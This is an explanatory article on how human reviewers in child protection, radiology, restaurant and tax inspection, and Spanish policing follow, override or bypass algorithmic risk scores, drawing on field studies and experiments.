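# How human reviewers respond to automated triage and risk scores

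## What is automated triage, and what can a reviewer do with a risk score?

Automated triage is the use of software to decide which cases get human review, in what order, or by whom. Organisations use it when cases arrive faster than staff can read them. Child-protection hotlines use it to sort reports of abuse, hospitals to sort brain scans, and security teams to sort alerts from computer networks. Most of these systems rely on a risk score, a number or band that estimates how likely a case is to involve the harm the organisation is looking for. A human reviewer then decides what to do about the case.

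Reviewers overrule some scores, leave others unread, and occasionally accept one that the rest of the file contradicts. Whether any of this is a mistake depends on what the score measures and what else the reviewer can see.

### From a phone call to a decision

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used one such system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in 2016 and 2017. When someone calls to report that a child may be in danger, the call worker hears the allegation and can also open the county's records on the family, which include past welfare involvement and criminal history. These records contain hundreds of data elements, too many to weigh systematically on every call.

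The tool uses the same records to run two statistical models for each child in the report. One estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that the hotline will receive another call about the child. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases. The call worker sees one number, the highest score that either model gives for any child in the report. A 19 can therefore reflect a high chance that one child will be placed outside the home or that someone will call again about a sibling.

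If any child's placement score reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should send an investigator. The worker can still screen the case out if a supervisor approves. Below 18, the worker can decide without a supervisor's approval. The score plays no part in some calls. The law requires an investigation when the caller alleges bodily injury or sexual abuse, and about 7.5% of reports produced no score.

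A threshold selects every case above it, however many there are. With a ranking, staff start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Allegheny officially had a threshold, but capacity still seems to have determined how many cases were investigated. The hotline sent about 45% of reports to investigation both before and after the tool was introduced, although the selection of families changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the steady rate to the agency investigating as many cases as its resources allow.

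### What the score is for

A risk score can determine which case a reviewer looks at first, whether anyone looks at a case at all, or what the reviewer decides. An error has different consequences in each use.

US device rules limit radiological triage software to influencing the order in which scans are read. The software analyses a scan and notifies listed clinicians that an urgent image is waiting. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2020) and reproduced by FindLaw, it does not mark any spot on the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases". The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, adds that the software passes on nothing from its analysis beyond triage and notification, so the radiologist learns that a scan may be urgent but not why. Such a notice is a flag if the case keeps its place in the queue,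 and re-ordering if the software moves the case up or down because of its score. In both cases somebody eventually reads every scan, so the harm from a bad score is delay.

The price is higher when the score decides whether a person sees the case at all. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat that decision as a problem separate from prediction. They divide the cases into a set S, which the software handles alone, and a set T, which people handle. For a case x, let g(x) be the software's error and f(x, k) the human error after k units of effort, where k might be the number of doctors who look. With a total budget of B units of human effort, the task is to choose the two sets, and the effort k(x) for each case in T, so as to

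minimise Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k(x)) over T, subject to Σ k(x) over T ≤ B.

If every case in T gets the same effort, the solution is to rank the cases by f minus g and give the software those where human error exceeds its own by the most. Raghu and colleagues call this difference a triage score, which is not the same as a risk score. A scan with unmistakable disease carries a high risk but may gain little from human review, while an ambiguous scan with a moderate risk may gain a lot. The researchers tested the idea on retinal photographs, looking for eye damage from diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, the algorithm alone 4%, and the two sharing the cases about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on some 40% of the images, which freed doctors to give harder ones additional readings. These 2019 figures cover one task, but the reasoning does not depend on them. An organisation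 that drops every case below some risk score is making the same allocation less precisely, because it ranks cases by risk when it should rank them by how much a human would help.

In Allegheny, the score served as advice to a worker who had already taken the call and was deciding whether to send an investigator. Her decision then determined whether anyone visited the family. A score can therefore be advice to one reviewer and still affect which cases reach the next.

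### What the reviewer can do

The reviewer can follow the score or override it by deciding against what the score or its attached rule recommends. An Allegheny worker, for example, could screen out a 19 or screen in a 3, and needed a supervisor's approval only for a case with the mandatory label. If the software ranks cases, the reviewer can take them in a different order. She can also bypass the score by ignoring it, picking cases through some other channel, or altering what goes into the calculation. An intake worker who left a field blank because she knew it would raise the score would be bypassing the tool while appearing to use it.

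Some of these responses are easier to detect than others. An override is visible in the records because the decision differs from the recommendation, but a reviewer who never looks at the score will still agree with it much of the time. This complicates the most common measure in this field, adherence, which is the share of cases in which the reviewer does what the system recommends. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the Allegheny tool would have recommended in the months before it existed. Call workers had sent 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory to investigation, without seeing any score. A raw adherence rate of 58% after the tool was introduced would therefore not have been evidence that it influenced decisions.

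Adherence is a behaviour, while trust is a reviewer's willingness to depend on the system without checking it fully. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Many studies go further and treat adherence as a measure of trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues object that this fails when the score leaves out something that matters to the decision. The Allegheny score estimated long-run risk from administrative records, and did not include what the caller had just said or whether the county had investigators available. A worker might think a score of 17 is accurate and still screen the case out because an investigator visited the family last month about the same allegation. Her colleague might think the tool is worthless and follow it anyway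 to avoid an argument with the supervisor. If adherence were used to measure trust, he would wrongly appear to trust the tool more than she does.

### Aversion and bias

Reviewers do sometimes depart from a score because they distrust it without good reason. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from another person, often after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on its cause. In the first, 361 laboratory volunteers played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the student had done relative to classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same facts. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, another made 15 forecasts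 of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus over ten paid rounds.

The model was the better bet in every condition of every study. In the admissions task its forecasts correlated with real outcomes at 0.53, against 0.16 for the humans. People who had watched it work were nonetheless less likely to choose it. In the first experiment average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among those who had seen nothing and 2.49 among those who had watched the model alone. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably dent people's confidence in themselves. Nor did it help much to see the comparison: across the five studies 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model win, and as a group they too shied away from it. (In one experiment,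 on airline passenger numbers, this last effect fell short of statistical significance among those who had seen the model win. A repeat with 1,036 people found it clearly.)

The effect was modest and may not carry over to reviewers. In that larger repeat, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right, 55% still bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it. The participants were laboratory and online volunteers with no professional stake in the task. They had to accept or reject the model for all the paid forecasts before these began, whereas a reviewer can read each file and decide case by case whether to accept the score. An override counts as aversion only if the reviewer would have taken the same advice from a colleague, which is seldom clear from override records.

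Automation bias is the opposite failing, in which a person relies on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite what their other instruments show. In a triage queue, a radiologist makes an error of omission by skimming past a bleed because the scan was not flagged. A call worker makes an error of commission by opening an investigation based on a high score that the records in front of her refute.

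Skitka tested 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator, where they tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

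The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. This was despite the aid leading to mistakes that nobody would otherwise have made. On average, the students with the aid guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. They relied on it too much despite underrating it, which is hard to explain if people follow an aid only as much as they trust it.

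Lee and See distinguish two errors in how people use automation: disuse, when they reject what it can do, and misuse, when they rely on it inappropriately. Which error is more likely with a triage system depends partly on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where a careful person could in principle establish the right answer, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts, where any method will sometimes be wrong. Triage can involve either kind of task. Detecting a bleed on a brain scan is a diagnostic task, while predicting whether a child will come to harm next year is a forecast, and people who use scores for such forecasts will see some of them turn out wrong.

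### What a departure costs

Suppose that 1,000 cases arrive, 20 of them harmful, and that staff have time to review 100 and recognise every harmful case they open. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 2%. Software ranks the cases by risk, and its top 100 include 14 of the 20 harmful ones. The precision of that list, the share of its cases that are harmful, is therefore 14%, and a reviewer who works through it will open 86 harmless files.

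| How staff fill the 100 slots | Harmful cases found, on average |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 2 |
| The top 100 on the list | 14 |
| 50 from the list, 50 at random from outside it | 7.3 |
| 50 from the list, 50 perfect picks from outside it | 13 |

When staff split their time between the list and their own picks, the 50 listed cases they review yield 7 harmful ones if they choose those 50 at random. The 900 cases outside the list contain the other 6 harmful ones, so 50 random picks from them yield 50 × 6/900, or about 0.3. To match the listed cases, the reviewers' own picks would need a hit rate of 14%, which is 21 times the rate outside the list. That is impossible here, because 50 picks at 14% would include 7 harmful cases and only 6 exist outside the list.

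When a reviewer replaces a small number of listed cases, the cases she drops matter as much as the ones she adds. If she drops ten at random, her own ten must produce 1.4 hits on average to break even. If she can see from the files that the ten she drops are harmless, she loses no hits by dropping them, and a single hit among her replacements puts her ahead.

No organisation sees all of this table, because it learns the outcome only for the cases that somebody chose to examine. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. If staff follow the list exactly, the 6 harmful cases outside it may never be discovered, and the organisation's records won't show that the ranking missed them. Staff could use ten slots for random checks outside the list, but they would find about 1.3 fewer harmful cases per batch, and more than nine times in ten the random checks would find nothing.

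## How often do reviewers depart from the order they are given?

It is hard to tell how much a list has changed a reviewer's work without knowing which cases she would have picked on her own. In early 2016, the inspections department of a large American city had its restaurant inspectors write down where they planned to go next before they received a list that mixed their choices with those of two algorithms. The algorithms' picks had more violations, but the inspectors mostly kept to their original plans. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues report in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024) that better predictions did not lead to better decisions.

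### Restaurant inspectors with a mixed list

An earlier working paper on the pilot, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes a department of 20 to 30 inspectors who were responsible for seeing every establishment in their ward at least twice a year and managed about 40% of them. The head inspector wanted them to put the greatest risks to public health first and short journeys second. The city gave a violation one point for something like standing water, two for a fault that made contamination more likely, and five for a direct risk of illness, such as poor refrigeration. Inspectors had a reason of their own to want good predictions, because missing a dirty restaurant could lead to complaints, which meant extra work without extra pay.

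The pilot ran for four periods of about two weeks. In each, the inspectors ranked the restaurants they planned to visit, and the city's data team produced two more rankings. One ordered restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other came from a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, which used past inspections and Yelp reviews and business details. The team took equal numbers of restaurants from the top of each ranking, removed duplicates, and shuffled the rest into a single list for each inspector. The department asked inspectors to work down the list in order.

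Because of the shuffle, an inspector who followed the list until her time ran out would have visited roughly the same share of restaurants from each source. The main results cover the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. Inspectors visited 280 of them, or 42%.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average violation points found |
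|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one of these | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had picked as one that only an algorithm had picked, and nearly all of them favored their own picks. Glaeser and colleagues say the algorithms' picks had over 50% more violations, which is cautious, since the averages in the table differ by more than 70%. Oddly, inspectors visited fewer than a third of the restaurants in the bottom row, which had appeared near the top of at least two rankings, often because the two algorithms agreed, even though the ones they did visit had the most violations of any group.

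The two algorithms performed about equally well, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

Inspectors would have left most restaurants unvisited even if they had followed the order exactly, because the lists contained 1,042 restaurants and they got to only 361, about 20 each. The low percentages alone are therefore little evidence that they departed from the order. The evidence is the gap between 58% and the high twenties. Halfway through, the city saw that inspectors could not finish their lists and began filling later lists with leftovers from earlier ones, up to 47 names per list. These later lists may have held unequal numbers of restaurants from each source.

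A more serious weakness of the violation figures is that nobody inspected the restaurants that inspectors skipped. If inspectors had picked out the dirtiest of the algorithms' suggestions and ignored the clean ones, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured the top of the algorithms' rankings. This is somewhat reassuring, but an inspector who knows a street may have reasons for choosing one restaurant over another that are not reflected in the rankings, and this check could not detect them. The inspectors' own lists are also an imperfect measure of their predictions, because the department had asked for the order in which they intended to make their visits, which could reflect convenience as well as risk.

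### Why algorithm aversion explains little of this

The volunteers in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments knew that they were choosing between themselves and a statistical model, but the restaurant inspectors didn't know that an algorithm was involved. The department told them that its data team had used data to add restaurants that were likely to have violations. It chose this wording partly to avoid resistance, and the inspectors reportedly liked the idea of using data. Aversion to algorithms is therefore unlikely to explain how they responded.

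The inspectors did know which suggestions were their own, though, because they had just submitted them. They may therefore simply have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's advice, and Glaeser and colleagues mention research that favours this explanation. The researchers also found hints that inspectors relied on rules of thumb. Inspectors thought older businesses, chains, seafood restaurants and cheaper places were more likely to have violations. The restaurants that only the inspectors had picked averaged 7.3 years old, compared with 1.7 years for the random forest's picks and 3.2 for those of the simple average.

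When city staff later asked inspectors why they had left the list, the most common answer was distance, which the algorithms had not taken into account. Inspectors said they tried to visit nearby restaurants, but their routes do not support this explanation very well. They often drove to their next restaurant when an unvisited one from the algorithms' lists was closer. They also did not choose restaurants whose inspections were significantly more overdue. The published article is somewhat less critical of the inspectors than the working paper. In it, Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve the department's other aims, but still conclude that they did not substantially improve on those aims overall.

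The city kept experimenting with targeted inspections for a few years and then returned to its old system. Other departments have had similar trouble. In one that offered its inspectors algorithmic recommendations, 14 of the 36 inspectors had never used them, and only four used them every week. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

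### Tax inspectors who avoided the algorithm's cases

Tax inspectors in Senegal behaved much like the restaurant inspectors, although the algorithm they avoided was worse. Until 2018 they chose all the firms they audited. The tax administration then used a risk score to select about half of the audits in the participating tax centres. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, describe the score as an explicit formula that inspectors could easily understand. It was based on discrepancies between a firm's tax returns and the records of customs, government purchasers and trading partners, and on figures that stood out from those of similar firms.

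In a full audit, a team of inspectors visits the firm and may collect information there for weeks. Each tax unit picked half of its full-audit cases, and the other half came from the score. A desk audit needs only one inspector, who works from her office. Each inspector picked 45% of her desk-audit cases, another 45% came from the score, and the remaining 10% were selected at random. Superiors pressed inspectors to put equal effort into all cases, but the experiment did not change anyone's pay or career incentives, so inspectors remained free to favour their own selections.

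Inspectors departed from the score's selections, but estimates of how much vary widely between versions of the study. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues reported that inspectors were four percentage points less likely to start an audit that the score had selected. The current version, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), puts the gap at 17 points. The earlier figure covers audits that inspectors started and the later one covers audits they conducted, which may explain some of the increase.

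The estimates of what the audits found have changed even more. The 2022 version reported that inspectors demanded statistically equivalent payments in the two kinds of case. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues said that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion, but the current version puts the figure at 47%. The World Bank has since released the code, in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), and its analysts confirmed that the code reproduces the published results. This rules out an arithmetic error but does not explain why the estimate nearly halved between the two abstracts, so the exact difference in detected evasion is best treated as unsettled.

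In an abstract for an interim version, Brockmeyer reports that differences in the firms' observable characteristics cannot explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. The firms inspectors chose themselves reported revenues 50% to 80% higher than those the score chose, so a preference for large firms might otherwise have seemed a likely explanation. Their reluctance to carry out the algorithm's audits was stronger for full audits than for desk audits.

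The researchers varied how much inspectors knew about each desk audit. According to the study's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, some cases came with no additional information, some with the three most important warning signs the algorithm detected, and some with those signs plus a spreadsheet of the firm's tax data. In the 2022 results, this information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly increase the amount recovered.

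The restaurant inspectors passed over listed cases that were, as far as anyone could measure, better targets than the ones they chose themselves, while the tax inspectors passed over listed cases that were worse, at least by the latest estimates. An outsider could not have told from how readily each group followed the list whether its departures improved the selection.

### Radiologists who rearrange a queue with no risk score in it

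Both groups of inspectors had chosen their own cases until researchers and managers intervened, so some reluctance to accept a list is unsurprising. But people who already work from a queue also rearrange it. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) studied 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who received their cases in a set order, which was not a ranking by risk, and could depart from it.

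The doctors moved up cases that resembled the ones they had just read and cases they expected to finish quickly. Both habits look efficient, because reading similar scans in a row means a doctor doesn't have to keep changing her frame of mind, and clearing the short cases first soon shortens the queue.

Both habits slowed the doctors down. A doctor might rearrange the queue more on a day that was already going badly, so comparing doctors who rearrange with doctors who don't would not isolate the effect. Cases reached doctors' queues at random, so some doctors had more opportunity to rearrange than others by chance. Ibanez and colleagues used that variation to estimate how rearranging affected productivity. Taking the shortest cases first was particularly harmful. Doctors read faster when similar cases happened to arrive together, but when they grouped the cases themselves, the time they spent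 looking for similar ones outweighed the benefit.

Experienced doctors rearranged their queues more than beginners did. They also lost less productivity by doing so.

These results concern speed and do not show whether any patient was harmed because a scan had to wait. They matter for automated triage because when a hospital adds a risk score to its queue, its reviewers are already in the habit of taking cases out of order. Suppose software moves a suspected bleed to second place, but the radiologist first reads a quick chest film from sixth place. In an adherence report, she would appear to have rejected the software's priority, even though she may have had no opinion about it.

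### A score whose influence faded

Reviewers' responses can also change after an organisation introduces a tool. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) follows a child-protection agency in a large county in the western United States that began using a risk score in December 2021. The score resembles the one in Allegheny but estimates only the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

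In this county, a small team has an hour to discuss up to four reports. It can close a report, send it for an informal family assessment, or open a formal investigation. The person leading the meeting could see the score on a dashboard, with a colour from green to red. The agency asked teams to treat the score as one more piece of information and did not say which decision should follow from which score. Teams therefore had no explicit recommendation to override, so Haim and Vaithianathan could only examine whether decisions changed when the score was available.

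Because of a technical limitation, the case-management system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, so the afternoon teams served as a comparison group. The data covered about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each a child named in a particular report.

The effects were small. The researchers conclude that access to the score led teams to take up fewer low-risk reports and to send more of those they did take up for the informal assessment. They found no corresponding effect on higher-risk reports. With the fullest set of controls, a team that used the score was about nine percentage points less likely to take up a low-risk report. But the people leading the meetings decided when to consult the score, and may have done so in unusual cases. When the researchers looked at whether the score was available, regardless of whether anyone consulted it, the equivalent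 difference was about four points.

Even these effects were concentrated in the first months and weakened afterwards, while recorded use of the tool rose. A manager who tracked only how often staff opened the dashboard would have missed the decline. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams may have learned from the score and no longer needed it to reach the same decisions, or that they had grown used to opening it and disregarding it. The score could also have become less accurate, for instance because reporting patterns shifted after the pandemic. Haim and Vaithianathan cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

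The colours themselves may have had some influence. The researchers compared reports whose estimated risk fell just on either side of a colour boundary, which should otherwise have been nearly identical. Teams were more likely to take up a report, and to investigate it formally, if it was just inside red rather than just inside orange. Most of the other boundaries made no difference. At the lowest boundary, teams were less likely to take up a report rated "low" risk than one rated "very low", which is hard to explain.

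These findings assume that morning and afternoon teams are comparable, and there is reason to doubt this. After the tool was introduced, morning teams took up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. A difference-in-differences analysis could adjust for this by subtracting the gap between the teams before the tool existed. The paper presents this as its main method, but its discussion of limitations says that unreliable timestamps made the comparison impossible, because the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period. The small size of the effect seems believable, but the estimates themselves and the claim that the score caused the effect deserve less confidence.

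### Police officers who rarely change the result

Spanish police seem to accept nearly every score they receive. When a woman reports violence by her partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire covering, for example, any economic problems the couple had and any controlling behaviour by the man. A system called VioGén converts the answers into a level of risk, and the police choose protective measures to match. These range from occasional, discreet checks on the woman at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

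An officer who thinks the woman is in greater danger can raise the level by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit begun in 2021 without access to the system's internal workings, gives the same percentage. It is unclear whether Eticas made its own count or repeated the earlier result, so its figure should not count as independent confirmation. An audit text in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, says officers raise the risk level in only 5% of cases, and in fewer when they feel overworked.

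Some of the scores that police accepted were followed by serious harm. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. Her death does not by itself establish automation bias, since the officers may have had no evidence against the rating.

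The 95% is limited evidence of how much officers defer to VioGén, because the officer fills in the questionnaire and so influences the score before she decides whether to keep it. If she is worried about a woman and chooses the more alarming answer when unsure, VioGén may produce the level she had in mind, and the records will show no override. AlgorithmWatch describes manual changes only as increases. If officers cannot lower the level, the records would not show when they thought it was too high. There is also no figure for how often officers would have chosen the same level without VioGén, though the share could be considerable, as it was in Allegheny before its tool arrived.

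### Comparing the settings

| Setting | What reviewers received | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant inspections, US city | A shuffled list of their own and two algorithms' picks | 58% of their own picks visited, 27% and 29% of the algorithms' | How much more often inspectors acted on their own picks |
| Tax audits, Senegal | A programme divided between their own picks and a risk score's | 17 points fewer of the score's audits conducted (4 points fewer started, in the 2022 version) | The same preference, as a difference in percentage points |
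| Radiology | A prescribed sequence without a risk score | Lower productivity when doctors rearranged it | The cost of reordering in time, without a rate of departure |
| Child protection, western US county | A score with no recommended decision | A small drop in low-risk reports taken up, which faded | How far access to the score changed decisions |
| VioGén, Spain | A risk level based on their own answers | 95% of automatic results kept | How often officers left the result unchanged |

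Only the first two results are directly comparable. Both measure a preference for one's own picks over an algorithm's, and the gap was about 30 percentage points among the restaurant inspectors and 17 among the tax inspectors. Spain's 95% implies a departure rate of 5%, but comparing that rate with those gaps would not show how much more obedient Spanish police are than American restaurant inspectors.

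The tasks also affected the departure rates, so two groups with the same opinion of their software could produce very different rates. Restaurant inspectors had nearly three times as many names as they could visit, so they had to skip most of them, and an inspector could depart from the list by driving somewhere else. Spanish officers had to assign a risk level to every woman who made a report, and the software had already filled one in, so an officer could depart from it only by deliberately changing the result.

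## When reviewers overrule a score, are they right?

Judging an override requires knowing what would have happened if the reviewer had followed the score, and records seldom show this. Suppose a hotline tool recommends 100 reports for investigation and the county can investigate only 100. Call workers accept 60 of the recommendations and replace the other 40 with reports they chose themselves. Investigators find harm in 30 of the 60 recommended cases and in 12 of the 40 that the workers added. Whether the workers chose better than the tool depends on how many of the 40 dropped cases involved harm, and nobody investigated those.

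| Harmful cases among the 40 dropped | Found with the workers' choices | Found by following the tool | Effect of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 34 | 8 more found |
| 12 | 42 | 42 | None |
| 20 | 42 | 50 | 8 fewer found |

The county's records would be the same in all three rows. This is an awkward case of the selective labels problem, because the missing outcomes are the ones needed to answer the question. Workers who drop a case usually have a reason, and if it is a good one, the dropped cases are safer than the recommended cases they kept. Half of those kept cases involved harm, so an analyst who assumed that the dropped cases were similar would estimate 20 harmful cases among the 40, which would make the overrides look like a serious mistake.

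Researchers have been able to get some of the missing information in a few places. In Allegheny County, a software fault showed workers some wrong scores, so researchers could check whether workers followed them anyway. In a Colorado county, researchers randomly chose which families' scores staff could see. In a large city on the US East Coast, defendants came before bail judges more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released provided evidence about the kind of people strict judges had jailed.

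### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

For the first two and a half years of the Allegheny tool, call workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the database sometimes sent the models zeros in place of a family's real history. Most displayed scores were still at or near the correct value. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the workers did not know about it. They could still see the correct history in the county's own records.

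Researchers later had both the score the worker saw for each report and the score she should have seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% to investigation when the score was too low and around 30% of the rest, so they were not simply following the display. The investigators' findings supported these decisions. Among the investigated families in that band, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. For reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers were as likely to investigate when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared.

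Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues reanalysed the fault in 2022, with roughly twice as many reports, because the errors had not occurred at random. The facts of a case partly predicted how wrong its score would be, which makes sense because only families with a history could have had that history missing from the database. The affected families might therefore have been in more danger than other families with the same corrected score. The new analysis compared reports with the same corrected score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, and checked whether each investigation led to services or a reopened case.

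The finding about low scores held up. Compared with correctly scored reports that had the same corrected score, reports displayed with too low a score had about 70% higher odds of being investigated, and nearly three times the odds that the investigation would lead to services or a reopened case. Workers seem to have noticed danger that even the corrected score understated.

The reanalysis suggests that workers did less well with scores that were too high. Reports that displayed the mandatory label by mistake were more likely to be investigated than similar reports without it, and those investigations were less likely to lead to anything. This is only a hint of automation bias, because the group contained just 41 reports and neither result met the researchers' 1% threshold for significance. It is compatible with the earlier 57%, since a mistaken label could still sway workers, though less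 than a correct one. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail decisions, found that an explicit recommendation itself changes decisions, possibly by making it harder to decide otherwise. Allegheny's rule that a supervisor had to approve dropping a mandatory case could well have that effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a comparable accident in Maryland, where clerical mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations for judges. The judges resisted recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but followed some that were mistakenly lenient. The hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Each group was more alert to one kind of error, perhaps the kind it considered worse.

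#### Did experience help?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that the workers may have succeeded because many of them had learned the job before the tool existed, and asked whether newer staff would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners who had never worked without it.

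Senior screeners investigated more often than junior screeners at every displayed score. At an average score of 13, the gap was roughly six percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the details of the case. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point raised their chance of investigating by 1.1 percentage points, against 0.8 for the seniors. But the juniors were just as good at catching scores that were too low. For reports without the mandatory label, the chance of investigation was higher when the score was too low than when the same displayed score was correct, by about 15 percentage points among juniors and 14 among seniors.

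This makes it less likely that years of practice without the tool explain the corrections. The call itself and the family's correct records, which were available to everyone, are the more plausible source. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of what happened to the children, so their study cannot show whether the seniors' greater readiness to investigate was wise. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the difference.

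The Allegheny fault was unusually easy to catch because the correct history was on another screen. When a working model scores a family wrongly, its inputs are accurate, so checking them against the records doesn't reveal the error. There is some evidence that decisions improved more generally after the tool was introduced. The share of investigations that led to services or a reopened case rose from 25% to 33%. But that figure covers only the families workers chose to investigate, so it has the same selective labels problem.

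### A trial that hid some scores at random

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by following every child, investigated or not, through hospital records. Their randomised trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five people met on weekday mornings, heard each report read aloud, looked up the family's history, and talked until they agreed on whether to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

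The score drew mostly on past child-welfare records, nearly all of which the teams could look up themselves. It did not use the allegation they had just heard. Managers encouraged teams to consult it but did not require them to, and it came with no recommendation. The teams' notes mention the score in 73% of the cases where it was available, but teams may have consulted it more often without noting it.

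Children whose teams had access to the score later came to less harm. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with access (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13.

These results need some caution. The injury figure falls short of the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.068), and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. The current version also excludes 544 children from an earlier draft's sample, because an overflow group that did not consult the tool had handled their cases. Repeat reports and removals from home showed no clear change, though the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals. The county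 could investigate only a limited number of families, so the gains might also have come at the expense of children in the other group. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but their estimates were imprecise.

#### How a score can help people who do not follow it

The teams did not achieve this by investigating the children with the highest scores. Whether or not they had access, they investigated about 30% of children and were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score.

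Access to the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate at a given score. The children had been divided at random, so the two groups were equally at risk to begin with. If the children one set of teams left alone later come to less harm than those the other set left alone, the first set must have been better at recognising who was safe. Among children left alone, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score. This difference was only marginally significant, but other evidence points the same way. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when teams lacked the tool and about 11% when teams had it.

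Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. The meeting notes give some support for this. Teams with access to the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words that separated past events from present ones, such as "prior" and "new". The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases. Access reduced the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations when the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and had no measurable effect otherwise.

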